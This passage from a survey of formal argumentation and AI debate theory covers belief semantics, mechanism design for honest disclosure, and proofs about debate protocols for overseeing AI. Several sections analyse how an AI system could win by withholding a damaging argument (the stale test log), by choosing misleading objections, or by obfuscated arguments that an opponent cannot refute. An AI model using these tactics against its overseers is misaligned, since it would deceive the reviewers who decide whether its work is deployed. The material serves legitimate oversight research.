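- discharging: the listener disbelieves an argument only if they believe one of its attackers.

Trusting rules out the 1, 0, 0 assignment, and discharging rules out rejection on the strength of two undecided attackers.

Small conditions like these are useful outside proofs too. Polberg and Hunter point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) that separate conditions can show where people depart from a semantics. For example, the reviewer's beliefs satisfy trusting and discharging at A, B, C and D but violate both at E, so the log is the thing to ask the reviewer about.

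### Beliefs that nobody stated

People will rarely give a number for every argument in a debate. To fill the gaps, Hunter and Thimm suggest using the probability function with the highest entropy among those that match the stated beliefs and satisfy the chosen conditions, because it adds the least information. When the conditions restrict only the beliefs in single arguments, this method treats the arguments as independent and keeps each belief as close to 0.5 as the conditions allow.

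For the reviewer who states 0.9 for C and 0.4 for E, the method puts A at 0.4, the top of its range. If the reviewer states only the 0.4 for E, then B and C get 0.5, D gets 0.6 and A again gets 0.4. But if we require only coherence, D no longer has to be at least 0.6, and every unstated belief, including the belief in A, gets 0.5. The modeller's choice of conditions therefore determines whether a reviewer who gives this one answer counts as rejecting A or as undecided about it.

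The method needs a unique function of highest entropy, which is guaranteed if the set of functions is closed and convex. A set is convex if any weighted average of two members is also a member. The set of coherent functions is convex, but Hunter and Thimm show that the set of rational functions is not. For example, suppose one function assigns a belief of 1 to an attacker and 0.4 to its target, and another assigns them 0.4 and 0.8. Both functions are rational, but their average, which assigns 0.7 and 0.6, is not. Hunter and Thimm list the set of ternary functions as convex, which is another mistake, since the average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, a value no ternary function can assign.

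Stated beliefs may also contradict the conditions, so that no function fits both. Hunter and Thimm, in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017), extend the approach to such cases by measuring how much the stated beliefs conflict with the graph and drawing conclusions despite the conflict.

The highest-entropy function treats arguments as independent, so with A at 0.4 and D at 0.6, it gives probability 0.24 to both being sound, even though D attacks A. Käfer, Baier and colleagues (2022), in *Admissibility in Probabilistic Argumentation*, object that conditions on belief in individual arguments cannot express how arguments depend on one another. They instead require that an argument and its attacker have zero probability of being accepted together.

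Their main example is a partly self-driving car that must decide whether to continue or stop. Three arguments that there is an obstacle ahead, each based on a different sensor, have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These sum to 1, so semi-optimism allows the belief in continuing to be 0, which amounts to certainty that the car should stop. But in their example the three arguments overlap so much that the chance of at least one being accepted is only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance that nothing from the sensors counts against continuing.

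Dependence can also strengthen a conclusion. Under grounded semantics, the patch was left undecided because the two engineers disagreed about whether the parser or the database layer repeats the input check. Suppose the reviewer is sure that exactly one of them is right but cannot tell which. Each account then gets 0.5, but B gets 0 because whichever account is right defeats it. If E gets 1, A can get 1 too. Käfer and colleagues defend this kind of verdict for a graph of the same shape. Coherence and semi-optimism alone would allow any belief in B between 0 and 0.5, and the highest-entropy method would give B 0.5, ignoring the reviewer's knowledge that exactly one engineer is right.

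A full probability function, though, needs a value for every set of arguments. The patch graph has 2⁵ = 32 sets, and a graph with 13 arguments has 8,192. Storing one belief per argument takes only 13 numbers for the larger graph, so designers of most practical persuasion systems would accept the loss of information.

### Changing beliefs after each move

A model of a debate's audience needs a rule for revising the audience's beliefs when somebody makes a new argument. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (Potyka, Polberg and Hunter, 2019) sets four requirements for such a rule.

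1. If the new constraints can be satisfied, the revised beliefs satisfy them.
2. If they cannot, the rule reports a failure.
3. Constraints with the same meaning have the same effect, however they are written.
4. Applying the same update a second time changes nothing.

Their rule satisfies the constraints while changing the beliefs as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a listener believes X to degree 0.6 and Y to degree 0.7, then notices that they conflict. Coherence requires the two beliefs to sum to at most 1, so the rule lowers each by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55.

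Potyka and colleagues measure change in the beliefs rather than in the probabilities of whole sets, because minimizing change in the set probabilities can have side effects. In the earlier example, no attack connects X and Y. Yet if the listener becomes certain of X, the smallest squared change to the set probabilities lowers the belief in Y from 0.7 to 0.6. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of change, lowers it to about 0.67. They find both results counterintuitive. The second is easier to defend than they allow, because it equals the ordinary conditional probability of Y given X, 0.4 / 0.6. In the listener's original probabilities, X and Y were slightly less likely to be sound together than if they were independent. Potyka and colleagues' own rule does not use this dependence, so it leaves Y at 0.7.

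Whether a defence restores belief depends on which conditions accompany the rule. Suppose the patch debate opens with A alone, which the reviewer believes to degree 0.8. The critic plays D, which the reviewer believes to degree 0.6, so coherence forces belief in A down to 0.4. The proponent answers with E, which this time the reviewer believes to degree 0.9, so belief in D falls to 0.1. Coherence now allows belief in A to rise as high as 0.9 but doesn't require it to rise, and an update rule that changes beliefs as little as possible leaves it at 0.4. A critic's objection could therefore keep belief in A low even after the reviewer has stopped believing the objection.

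Adding semi-optimism restores the belief, an effect that argumentation theorists call reinstatement, but it goes too far. The floor for A becomes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the reviewer ends up more confident than before anyone objected. Sometimes that is reasonable, because surviving a serious objection can be evidence for a claim. But semi-optimism ignores the reviewer's earlier belief, so it would set the same floor of 0.9 if the reviewer had started at 0.2.

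Potyka and colleagues reproduce one participant's shift in belief from 0 to 0.19 in a persuasion trial on university fees. They chose the constraints themselves, so the match illustrates the rule but does not test it.

The probabilities in all of this work represent the listener's beliefs. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol for AI oversight, also uses probabilities for claims, but one of the debaters assigns them.

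### Support and doubted attacks

A listener can believe an argument without accepting that it counts against another. Polberg and colleagues describe someone listening to a radio discussion about raising taxes on the rich. She believes the statistics showing that rich people are moving abroad, but doesn't see them as a reason against the tax. Polberg and colleagues represent this by giving each attack between arguments its own degree of belief. Conditions such as coherence then apply only to attacks that the listener believes.

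This can reverse the verdict on the patch. Suppose the reviewer still believes D to degree 0.6 but thinks tests are irrelevant to such a small change. The reviewer then sees no attack from D on A, so B is the only attacker left. Coherence and semi-optimism now require a belief in A of exactly 0.9, up from at most 0.4, though the reviewer's beliefs in B, C, D and E are the same.

The epistemic graphs of Hunter and colleagues go further. An arrow may represent attack, support or some other influence, and a set of constraints states how belief in some arguments restricts belief in others. If S is "A second engineer approved the patch", one reviewer's constraints might include

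if P(S) > 0.5 and P(D) < 0.5, then P(A) > 0.5.

A reviewer who attaches no weight to approvals would have the same arguments without this constraint.

Hunter and colleagues illustrate the need for such freedom with two passengers on a train, Jack and Jill, who are considering whether it will arrive on time. A travel app predicts that it will. Jack has found the app unreliable, so he fully believes that it made this prediction but doesn't change his view of when the train will arrive. Jill has always found her app reliable, so she takes the same message as a reason to expect the train to be on time. Because they fill in the unstated conclusion differently, only Jill has an argument that the train will be on time.

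Because of this flexibility, an epistemic graph predicts little by itself. With suitable constraints, it can fit almost any pattern of beliefs, including a contradictory one. Its predictions come entirely from the constraints, which someone has to identify for the particular audience.

### Describing an audience or correcting it

One source of constraints is data on what people believe. Hunter devised a method that turns each survey respondent's answers into an if-then rule and keeps the rules that fit enough of the other respondents. Chi (2022), in *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs*, noticed that such rules can contradict the graph. One respondent in an Italian survey believed two relevant arguments at 0.6 each, disbelieved another at 0.3, and believed the argument they bear on at only 0.4. Someone with these views should have believed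 that last argument, according to the attacks and supports in the graph. Chi therefore filters out rules that break certain standards, for instance by combining belief in an argument with belief in its attacker. Chi's reason is that most people in a sample may share an error or be lying.

This filter would be a mistake in a model meant to predict people. If most listeners believe both an argument and its attacker, a persuader who assumes otherwise will choose the wrong moves, and a researcher who deletes the rules that don't fit removes the evidence against the model. The filter makes sense only if the rules are meant as a standard for listeners to meet. Hunter and Thimm's conditions can be used either to predict listeners or to set a standard for them, but they are not equally suited to both.

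Coherence has the best claim to be a standard for what people should believe. If two arguments cannot both be sound, probability theory requires the beliefs in them to sum to at most 1. This justification holds only if the attack is a real conflict and the listener reads both arguments as the modeller does. Coherence is demanding as a description of what people do believe, because it constrains exact degrees of belief that they may never have formed. Hunter and Thimm favour the rational condition for modelling audiences, since it respects the attacks and leaves people more latitude.

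Foundedness is a poor standard for anyone hearing an actual debate, because it requires them to be certain of every claim that nobody has answered. That makes sense only if the graph already contains every relevant objection. Semi-optimism has a subtler fault, which is that it sets a minimum belief only for arguments that have been attacked. A listener may believe an unsupported claim to 0.2 while it is unattacked, but once someone raises an objection that the listener believes to 0.1, they must believe the claim to at least 0.9. A debater facing such a listener could gain by raising weak objections to their own claim. The condition treats disbelief in the objections as evidence for the claim, when the listener may have no reason to believe the claim.

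The choice of conditions can change which arguments a judge accepts. In their example from the university-fees trial, Potyka and colleagues assume that a person's belief in an attacked argument is 1 minus the average belief in its attackers. With B at 0.1 and D at 0.6, A comes to 0.65, so the reviewer accepts the patch they had to reject under coherence. People who average in this way are incoherent, since their beliefs in A and D sum to 1.25 and coherence allows at most 1. But if judges do form beliefs this way, debaters will learn to persuade incoherent judges.

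Correcting a judge's stated beliefs before reading off the verdict can change the verdict. Suppose a reviewer reports 0.8 for D and 0.7 for A. The smallest change that restores coherence lowers D to 0.55 and A to 0.45, so a reviewer who said that the patch was safe now counts as rejecting it. That may be an improvement, but enforcing foundedness could make the verdict worse. If a reviewer gives E only 0.4 because they have noticed that the log comes from an earlier version of the patch, the correction raises C and E to 1. Coherence and semi-optimism then raise A to 1 as well, and the team deploys a patch that the reviewer had good reason to stop.

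## Theory: when hiding or selecting arguments pays

In the debate over the code patch, the stale log affects the verdict only if somebody mentions it. Suppose the AI system that wrote the patch is the only participant who knows that the log comes from an earlier version. Mentioning this would get the patch rejected, so the system has a reason not to. Argument graphs and belief functions can't represent that choice, because they start from the arguments already in the debate. Economists study such choices with mechanism design, the theory of designing rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result.

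### Hiding an argument that hurts one's own side

*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies this theory to argument graphs. Each agent privately holds a set of arguments. All agents simultaneously reveal some or all of their arguments, and a judge pools them and applies grounded semantics. The judge makes no mistakes about which arguments attack which or about the labels. Agents can hide arguments but can't make them up, because an outside verifier expels anyone who presents an argument they don't have. Rahwan and Larson consider hiding the more insidious kind of lie because it is almost impossible to detect.

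For the patch, bring back F, the argument that the log comes from an earlier version, and divide the arguments among three agents.

| Agent | Holds | Wins if the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A, C, F | A, "This code patch is safe to deploy" |
| Test engineer | E | E, "The log shows that they ran" |
| Critic | B, D | D, "The tests were never run" |

If everyone reveals all their arguments, D is in and A is out, as before. If the AI system withholds F, only the original five arguments remain, and A is in. F does not attack A itself, but it removes A's defence, because F attacks E, E attacks D and D attacks A. When a chain from one argument to another has an odd number of attacks, as this one does with three, the first argument indirectly attacks the second.

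In 2009, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, analysed agents like these, who each want one particular argument accepted. They call it the agent's focal argument. They ask when revealing everything is a dominant strategy, meaning that it serves the agent at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others reveal. With grounded semantics and no fabrication, the exact condition is this:

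- for every agent, and whatever the others reveal, if the focal argument fails when the agent reveals everything, it also fails when the agent hides any part of what it holds.

That nearly restates the definition of a dominant strategy, and Rahwan and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply. They therefore add a condition that a designer can check on the graph. Honesty is dominant if none of an agent's arguments attacks its focal argument, directly or indirectly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the AI system also had an unattackable second log proving that the tests ran on this version, D would fail in any case, so hiding F would gain nothing even though F still indirectly attacks A.

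The 2008 paper instead gave agents the goal of getting as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. In its example, an agent holds three arguments, one of which indirectly attacks the other two. If the agent reveals all three, only one is accepted, but if it hides the attacking argument, the other two are accepted. Rahwan and Larson prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for such agents if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of its own. They also state the converse, that honesty is dominant only if this condition holds, but their proof considers only that one example. The patch debate is a counterexample to the converse. F indirectly attacks A, yet an AI system that only wanted to maximize its number of accepted arguments would never gain by hiding F, because revealing F adds one accepted argument (F itself) and removes at most one (A).

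Honesty is harder to ensure under preferred semantics, because it may return several labellings and the judge has to pick one. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, shows that, in general, no unbiased way of choosing among the preferred labellings makes honesty a dominant strategy. This is another reason, besides its caution, to prefer the grounded rule for oversight.

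Even when honesty is a dominant strategy, winning doesn't imply truth. The judge reaches the verdict that grounded semantics gives on everything the agents collectively know. If none of them knows that the log is stale, the judge wrongly accepts A.

The obvious remedy for hiding arguments is an opponent who knows the same things. F defends D, so a critic who knew F would present it, and the AI system would gain nothing by withholding it. A critic that is a second copy of the same model, with access to the same files, may well know F. Proofs that honest play is an equilibrium in AI debate rely on an equally informed opponent.

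Rahwan and colleagues also remove the verifier and let agents fabricate arguments. Their checkable condition must then also require that no argument outside an agent's own set defends its focal argument, even through a longer chain. The patch debate fails this requirement because E defends A, and without a verifier the AI system could assert E without having seen any log. The added requirement assumes that no useful lies are available, so it is little help to anyone supervising a system that may lie.

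In their survey *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) treat hiding as an inherent feature of adversarial argument, as in a courtroom, and observe that honesty is the best policy only in very restrictive circumstances. An agent may not need to hide anything if it can influence which considerations count. In *Choosing the Lens*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) construct an example in which an argument fails under every ranking of the relevant perspectives when all of them count, but succeeds once the agent gets some excluded. Finding such an exclusion is NP-complete under grounded semantics in one version of their model, but this is a worst-case result and offers little protection in a debate with only a few perspectives.

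### A listener with time for two arguments

Rahwan and Larson's judge can take in every argument, but a busy reviewer can't, so even a debater with nothing to hide must choose which arguments to present. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask which debate rules result in the fewest mistakes by the listener under this limit.

Their model has five equally weighted pieces of evidence, each favouring one side or the other, and the right verdict is the one that at least three pieces favour. Both debaters know which side each piece favours, but the listener doesn't and can hear only two arguments. In each argument, a debater can only point to a piece of evidence that does favour its own side.

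Suppose the five pieces are test suites, and the patch should ship if it passed at least three. The proponent can report passes and the critic can report failures. A rule's score is the number of the 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of results for which it gives the wrong verdict.

The simplest rule is to ship the patch if the proponent can report any two passes. This rule wrongly ships the patch in all ten patterns with exactly two passes. A better rule splits the suites into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires two passes from the same group. Any patch with at least three passes has two in one group, so every good patch ships. A bad patch ships only if its two passes are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, which makes four mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule with a single speaker makes fewer.

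The minimum rises to five if each debater gets one argument and both speak at once. Letting the proponent go first and the critic reply lowers it to three, under the following rule.

| The proponent reports a pass on suite | The critic wins only by reporting a failure on suite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

A patch that passed only suites 1 and 2 wrongly ships, because the proponent reports the pass on suite 1 and the critic cannot report a failure on suite 2. The same happens with a patch that passed only suites 3 and 4. A patch that passed only suites 1, 3 and 5 is wrongly rejected, because the critic can answer each of those passes. The verdict is right for the other 29 patterns of passes and failures.

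Under this rule, a failure on suite 3 does not answer a pass on suite 1, even though the two suites count equally. The reason is that a critic who replies with suite 3 has in effect admitted that suite 2 passed, since citing a failure there would have won. The listener then knows that suites 1 and 2 passed and suite 3 failed, so the patch is bad only if suites 4 and 5 both failed. If all patterns of passes and failures are equally likely, the chance that the patch is good is 3/4.

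People seem to have some intuition for this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students how they would answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok, given equally solid evidence of improvement in four other capitals. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the nearest, and no other city got more than 21%. In another question, about 69% of 58 students thought a television report about Wednesday was a better reply to one about Tuesday than a report about Thursday was. The surveys are small, and they measured which reply people found persuasive, not whether listeners reach better verdicts by interpreting replies this way.

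In the basic model, the listener follows a rule fixed in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a listener who draws correct inferences from what the debaters choose to say, and show that the three-mistake rule can still be an equilibrium. But in another equilibrium, which they call particularly natural, the debaters go through the evidence in order and the listener makes seven mistakes despite reasoning correctly.

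Debate can also work without a ban on false statements. Suppose the proponent must name three suites as passes, and the critic wins by showing that one of them failed. If the patch is good, the proponent can name three real passes, and the critic cannot refute them. A bad patch has at most two passes, so any three suites named include a failure, which the critic can show. The listener always reaches the right verdict and checks at most one result. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this rule only in passing, but it is the closest of their rules to AI debate. The correct side wins because the critic knows every result and the listener can verify a single failure. Both conditions are much harder to meet when the claim is a long piece of reasoning.

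In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) generalise the problem. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 cases for one answer, and another can cite only 8 for the other. The politician has time for just four cases from each and does not know which economist has more. An economist who cites a false case loses at once.

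The solution relies on the stronger economist having 35,960 ways to choose four cases, while the weaker one has only 70. Before the debate, the politician marks about 0.45% of all selections at random and announces that a marked selection beats an unmarked one. The stronger side will have about 160 marked selections and the weaker side usually none. If both present marked selections, the politician looks up the winner in a randomly filled table, also announced in advance. When the economists know each other's evidence, such a rule picks the right one at least 99.99% of the time. When they don't, the politician can rank all selections at random and favour the higher one, which gives the wrong result about 0.2% of the time (70 / 36,030).

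These figures hold only if the listener knows the odds of each scenario, commits to the rule and can verify every case cited. Even then, the rule only identifies the side with more evidence. That answers the politician's question, but it would be a poor way to judge the patch, because there one undefeated objection outweighs any number of reassurances. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

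### Arguing before a judge of unknown type

Debaters may also be unsure which attacks the judge will recognise. *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games* (Grossi and van der Hoek, 2012) models this by assigning a probability to each argument graph the judge might have in mind. In its example, a prosecutor relies on a witness who saw the defendant leave the scene of a murder. The defence can object that the witness is short-sighted, but the prosecutor can reply that she was wearing glasses. The defence can instead object that the scene was too dark and she was too far away, and the prosecutor has no reply to this. Both lawyers believe the judge is one of three types.

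| Probability | How the judge treats the objections | Objection that wins for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | dismisses eyesight, accepts darkness | darkness |
| 0.5 | accepts eyesight but also the reply about glasses, dismisses darkness | none |
| 0.4 | accepts eyesight, dismisses both the reply and darkness | eyesight |

If the lawyers knew the judge's type, the defence would pick the winning objection whenever there was one, and the prosecutor would win with probability 0.5. That is also the probability that grounded semantics accepts the testimony. Without knowing the type, the defence has to choose one objection. Darkness wins with probability 0.1 and eyesight with probability 0.4, so the defence argues eyesight and the prosecutor wins with probability 0.6. If the lawyers swapped the probabilities they assign to the first and third types, the defence should argue darkness instead,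 even though the facts about the witness and the street would be the same.

The extra 0.1 comes from the judge who would have accepted the darkness objection but never hears it. Grossi and van der Hoek conjecture that allowing several arguments in one move would restore the match between winning and acceptance. Their 2013 paper, *Audience-Based Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, presents a class of games in which the match provably holds despite uncertainty about the audience. The critic of the patch has the same problem under the rules of Irving and colleagues, and must guess which objection, B or D, the reviewer will take seriously.

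Every judge in this model applies grounded semantics correctly, but only to the attacks that judge recognises, which may be the wrong ones. The lawyers can't invent arguments, but they can mislead by choosing which ones to present. Suppose the street really was too dark and the witness really was wearing her glasses. The defence's best move is to ignore the sound objection about the dark street and press the one about her eyesight, which has a good answer, hoping the judge won't accept that answer. A debater trained against a fixed judge would have the same incentive, and could act on it better with a more accurate user model (its estimate of what the listener believes and cares about). Researchers have tried a version of this on people, using a program that searches a tree of possible dialogues for the most promising argument.

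### Arguments that nobody listed in advance

All these games fix the possible arguments before anyone speaks, but real debaters think of new ones as they go. One side's statement can even supply the other with an argument it could not have made before. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a murder suspect whose identity card turned up near the scene. He says somebody stole it. When accused of being the only person nearby, he says he was at a facility elsewhere at the time. But the facility admits nobody without an identity card, so his accuser can now use the alibi to refute his claim that the card was stolen.

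Rahwan and colleagues have a partial answer. Under their checkable condition, an agent need not know every argument, only that no chain of attacks can lead from its own arguments to a defeat of its focal argument. But to know that, the agent must account for every linking argument that anyone might think of. The suspect presumably saw no conflict between his alibi and the theft until the prosecutor mentioned the entry rule.

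Another approach is to model a player's ignorance of the opponent's arguments. Governatori and colleagues study games in which neither player knows the other's private arguments. In *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (2013), Rienstra and colleagues add "virtual arguments", which the agent doesn't know but assumes exist and interact with the ones it knows. Their simulated agents did better in dialogues when they used virtual arguments. Virtual arguments make a debater suitably cautious, but someone still has to guess how many unknown arguments there are and what they attack.

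The objection weakens the guarantees of honesty more than the examples of manipulation. A guarantee has to cover every argument that could come up, so a single unforeseen one can break it. In the stale log example, by contrast, the AI system gains by hiding F if the verdict depends on the log and nobody else discovers that the log is out of date, no matter how open-ended the debate is.

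## Theory: what has been proved about AI debate

Theorists of AI debate ask how hard a question a weak judge can settle by listening to strong debaters, and how much work the judge and the debaters must do. They avoid relying on a fixed list of possible arguments. Most of their answers come from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

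### How hard a question a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in P. If one debater, Alice, may present a piece of evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. If an opponent, Bob, may then reply, Alice wins when

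∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means she can make a statement x about the question q such that the judge H rules for her whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this kind.

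One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, so she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count again. She claims one prime in {13, 14} and one in {15, 16}. Bob challenges the last pair, Alice has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge checks that it isn't. Four challenges are enough for 16 numbers, and 30 would be enough for a billion.

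The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For example, suppose a circuit of about a million (2²⁰) logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge can then settle the question by reading 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means and three for its output and two inputs.

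In both results, Bob always knows where the lie is. Finding it is easy with 16 numbers, but with numbers hundreds of digits long he would have to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" because they do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

### Feature debate: a judge with beliefs and little patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models a judge more like the audiences of the epistemic approach, with degrees of belief and limited patience. In feature debate, the paper's simplest model, a world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function of these features, and both debaters know all the features.

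1. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns revealing features, N each.
3. The judge updates on the revealed features and arrives at an estimate.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge has accurate prior beliefs but doesn't consider why a debater revealed one feature and not another. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, by contrast, could learn from what a debater left out.

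If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal them all alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a patch is safe only if ten independent conditions hold, and the judge gives each an even chance. All ten hold, but the honest debater has time to show only six. The judge then believes that the patch is safe with probability 1/2⁴, or about 6%. The opponent only has to talk about something else.
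- **Unstable debates.** If the question is whether an odd number of the ten conditions hold, the judge stays at 50% until the last one comes out. A judge who expects conditions to fail instead swings between near-certain yes and near-certain no with each condition shown to hold.
- **Stalling.** A debater reveals an unlikely problem, and the judge's estimate collapses until the other side spends a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. Enough such problems use up the honest debater's turns.

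They also suggest reversing the speaking order as a practical test. If speaking last brings a large advantage, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. The order makes no difference when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because their weights add up and each debater does best by presenting the strongest arguments available.

### The case against Dung's graphs

Kovařík and Carey consider the literature on argument graphs less relevant to AI debate because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract claims and takes the structure of arguments as given. They want to study instead how arguments relate to an underlying world.

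The point about retraction is weak. Adding F, the argument that the log is stale, to the patch graph changes A from accepted to rejected, but nobody withdraws A. Only the conclusion changes, and that happens in AI debate too, as in the holiday example. The judge in an unstable feature debate changes position far more often.

A better objection is that argument graphs don't record commitments. Since a graph leaves out the speakers, it provides no way to penalise a debater for self-contradiction. Kovařík and Carey think commitments are critical to the success of debate. But the work they recommend for modelling them, Henry Prakken's 2006 paper on formal systems for persuasion dialogue, is itself part of formal argumentation.

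Their other reason is much stronger. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to an answer that is true in the actual world. That definition cannot apply to a bare argument graph, which has no world in it. We could add a world to the patch example by specifying whether the upstream check exists, whether the tests ran and whether the log is current. These facts would determine which arguments a well-informed debater could honestly make. For example, the debater could honestly make F only if the log was stale. We could then ask whether grounded semantics accepts A in exactly those worlds where the patch is safe. But we would first have to work out which facts make which arguments available, and Dung's theory doesn't help with that.

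In feature debate, something like attacks can be derived from the world being debated. In the stalling example, the problem counts against the claim and the fix counts against the problem, as in a chain of two attacks. The unstable example can't be translated this way, because whether a condition counts for or against the claim depends on how many others the judge has already seen.

### Arguments too large to refute

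Bob may be unable to find the lie in Alice's argument. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, which had arisen in experiments without anyone designing it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime, so both know that at least one of her ten claims is false. But to say which, Bob would have to factor x, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently.

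Bob can only guess which sub-claim is false. If one sub-claim in ten is false at every level, he reaches the flaw after six levels in one debate out of a million. Alice can tell her lie with almost no effort, while Bob needs far too much effort to refute it. This is the reverse of the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Writing the whole argument out

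*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces a protocol in which Alice must write out every step of her reasoning, and each step must be small enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can check all the steps in about the time it takes to carry them out, so an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can no longer obfuscate about x, because she would have to write out a check for every possible factor.

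They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any small question in a single step. Because people disagree, the oracle can also be one that answers "yes" with some probability. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

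Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem includes a number K that limits this effect. If every probability is off by at most ε, the final probability may change by at most about Kε. The number of human judgements then grows with K², not with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgements of the single disputed step. The computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants. The result describes how the number of judgements grows and is not an estimate of how many would be needed in practice.

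A bigger drawback is that the full argument has to exist before the debate starts. For a large code change, Alice would need documentation that already answered every plausible criticism, whereas debate was originally appealing because the debaters could develop only the part in dispute.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols in which a single AI system convinces the judge without an opponent. They work if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, or if the oracle has a special algebraic structure.

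### Letting the opponent be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets the debaters go into detail only where they disagree and no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong.

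Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one is false but he can't tell which, and gives each sub-claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice's original claim a probability of 0. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from these errors.

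An honest Alice can win if she can answer all her sub-claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward low whether or not her argument is stable, using an amount of computation comparable to hers. The protocol is therefore conservative, and rejects a true claim if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it.

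The guarantee has several limits.

- Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims that is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time.
- The guarantee against lies holds on average over questions, so it doesn't rule out failure on a particular one.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so she must commit to hers first. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium.
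- The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that consults the truth at every step. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run the procedure to obtain him.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was also wrong, because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

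### Checking sub-claims at random

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with random checks instead of estimates.

1. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. An aggregation rule, agreed in advance, computes the answer to the claim from her answers to the sub-claims. If the result isn't what she claimed, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
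4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more, and they debate it in the same way.
5. After d levels, the judge checks the one remaining sub-claim.

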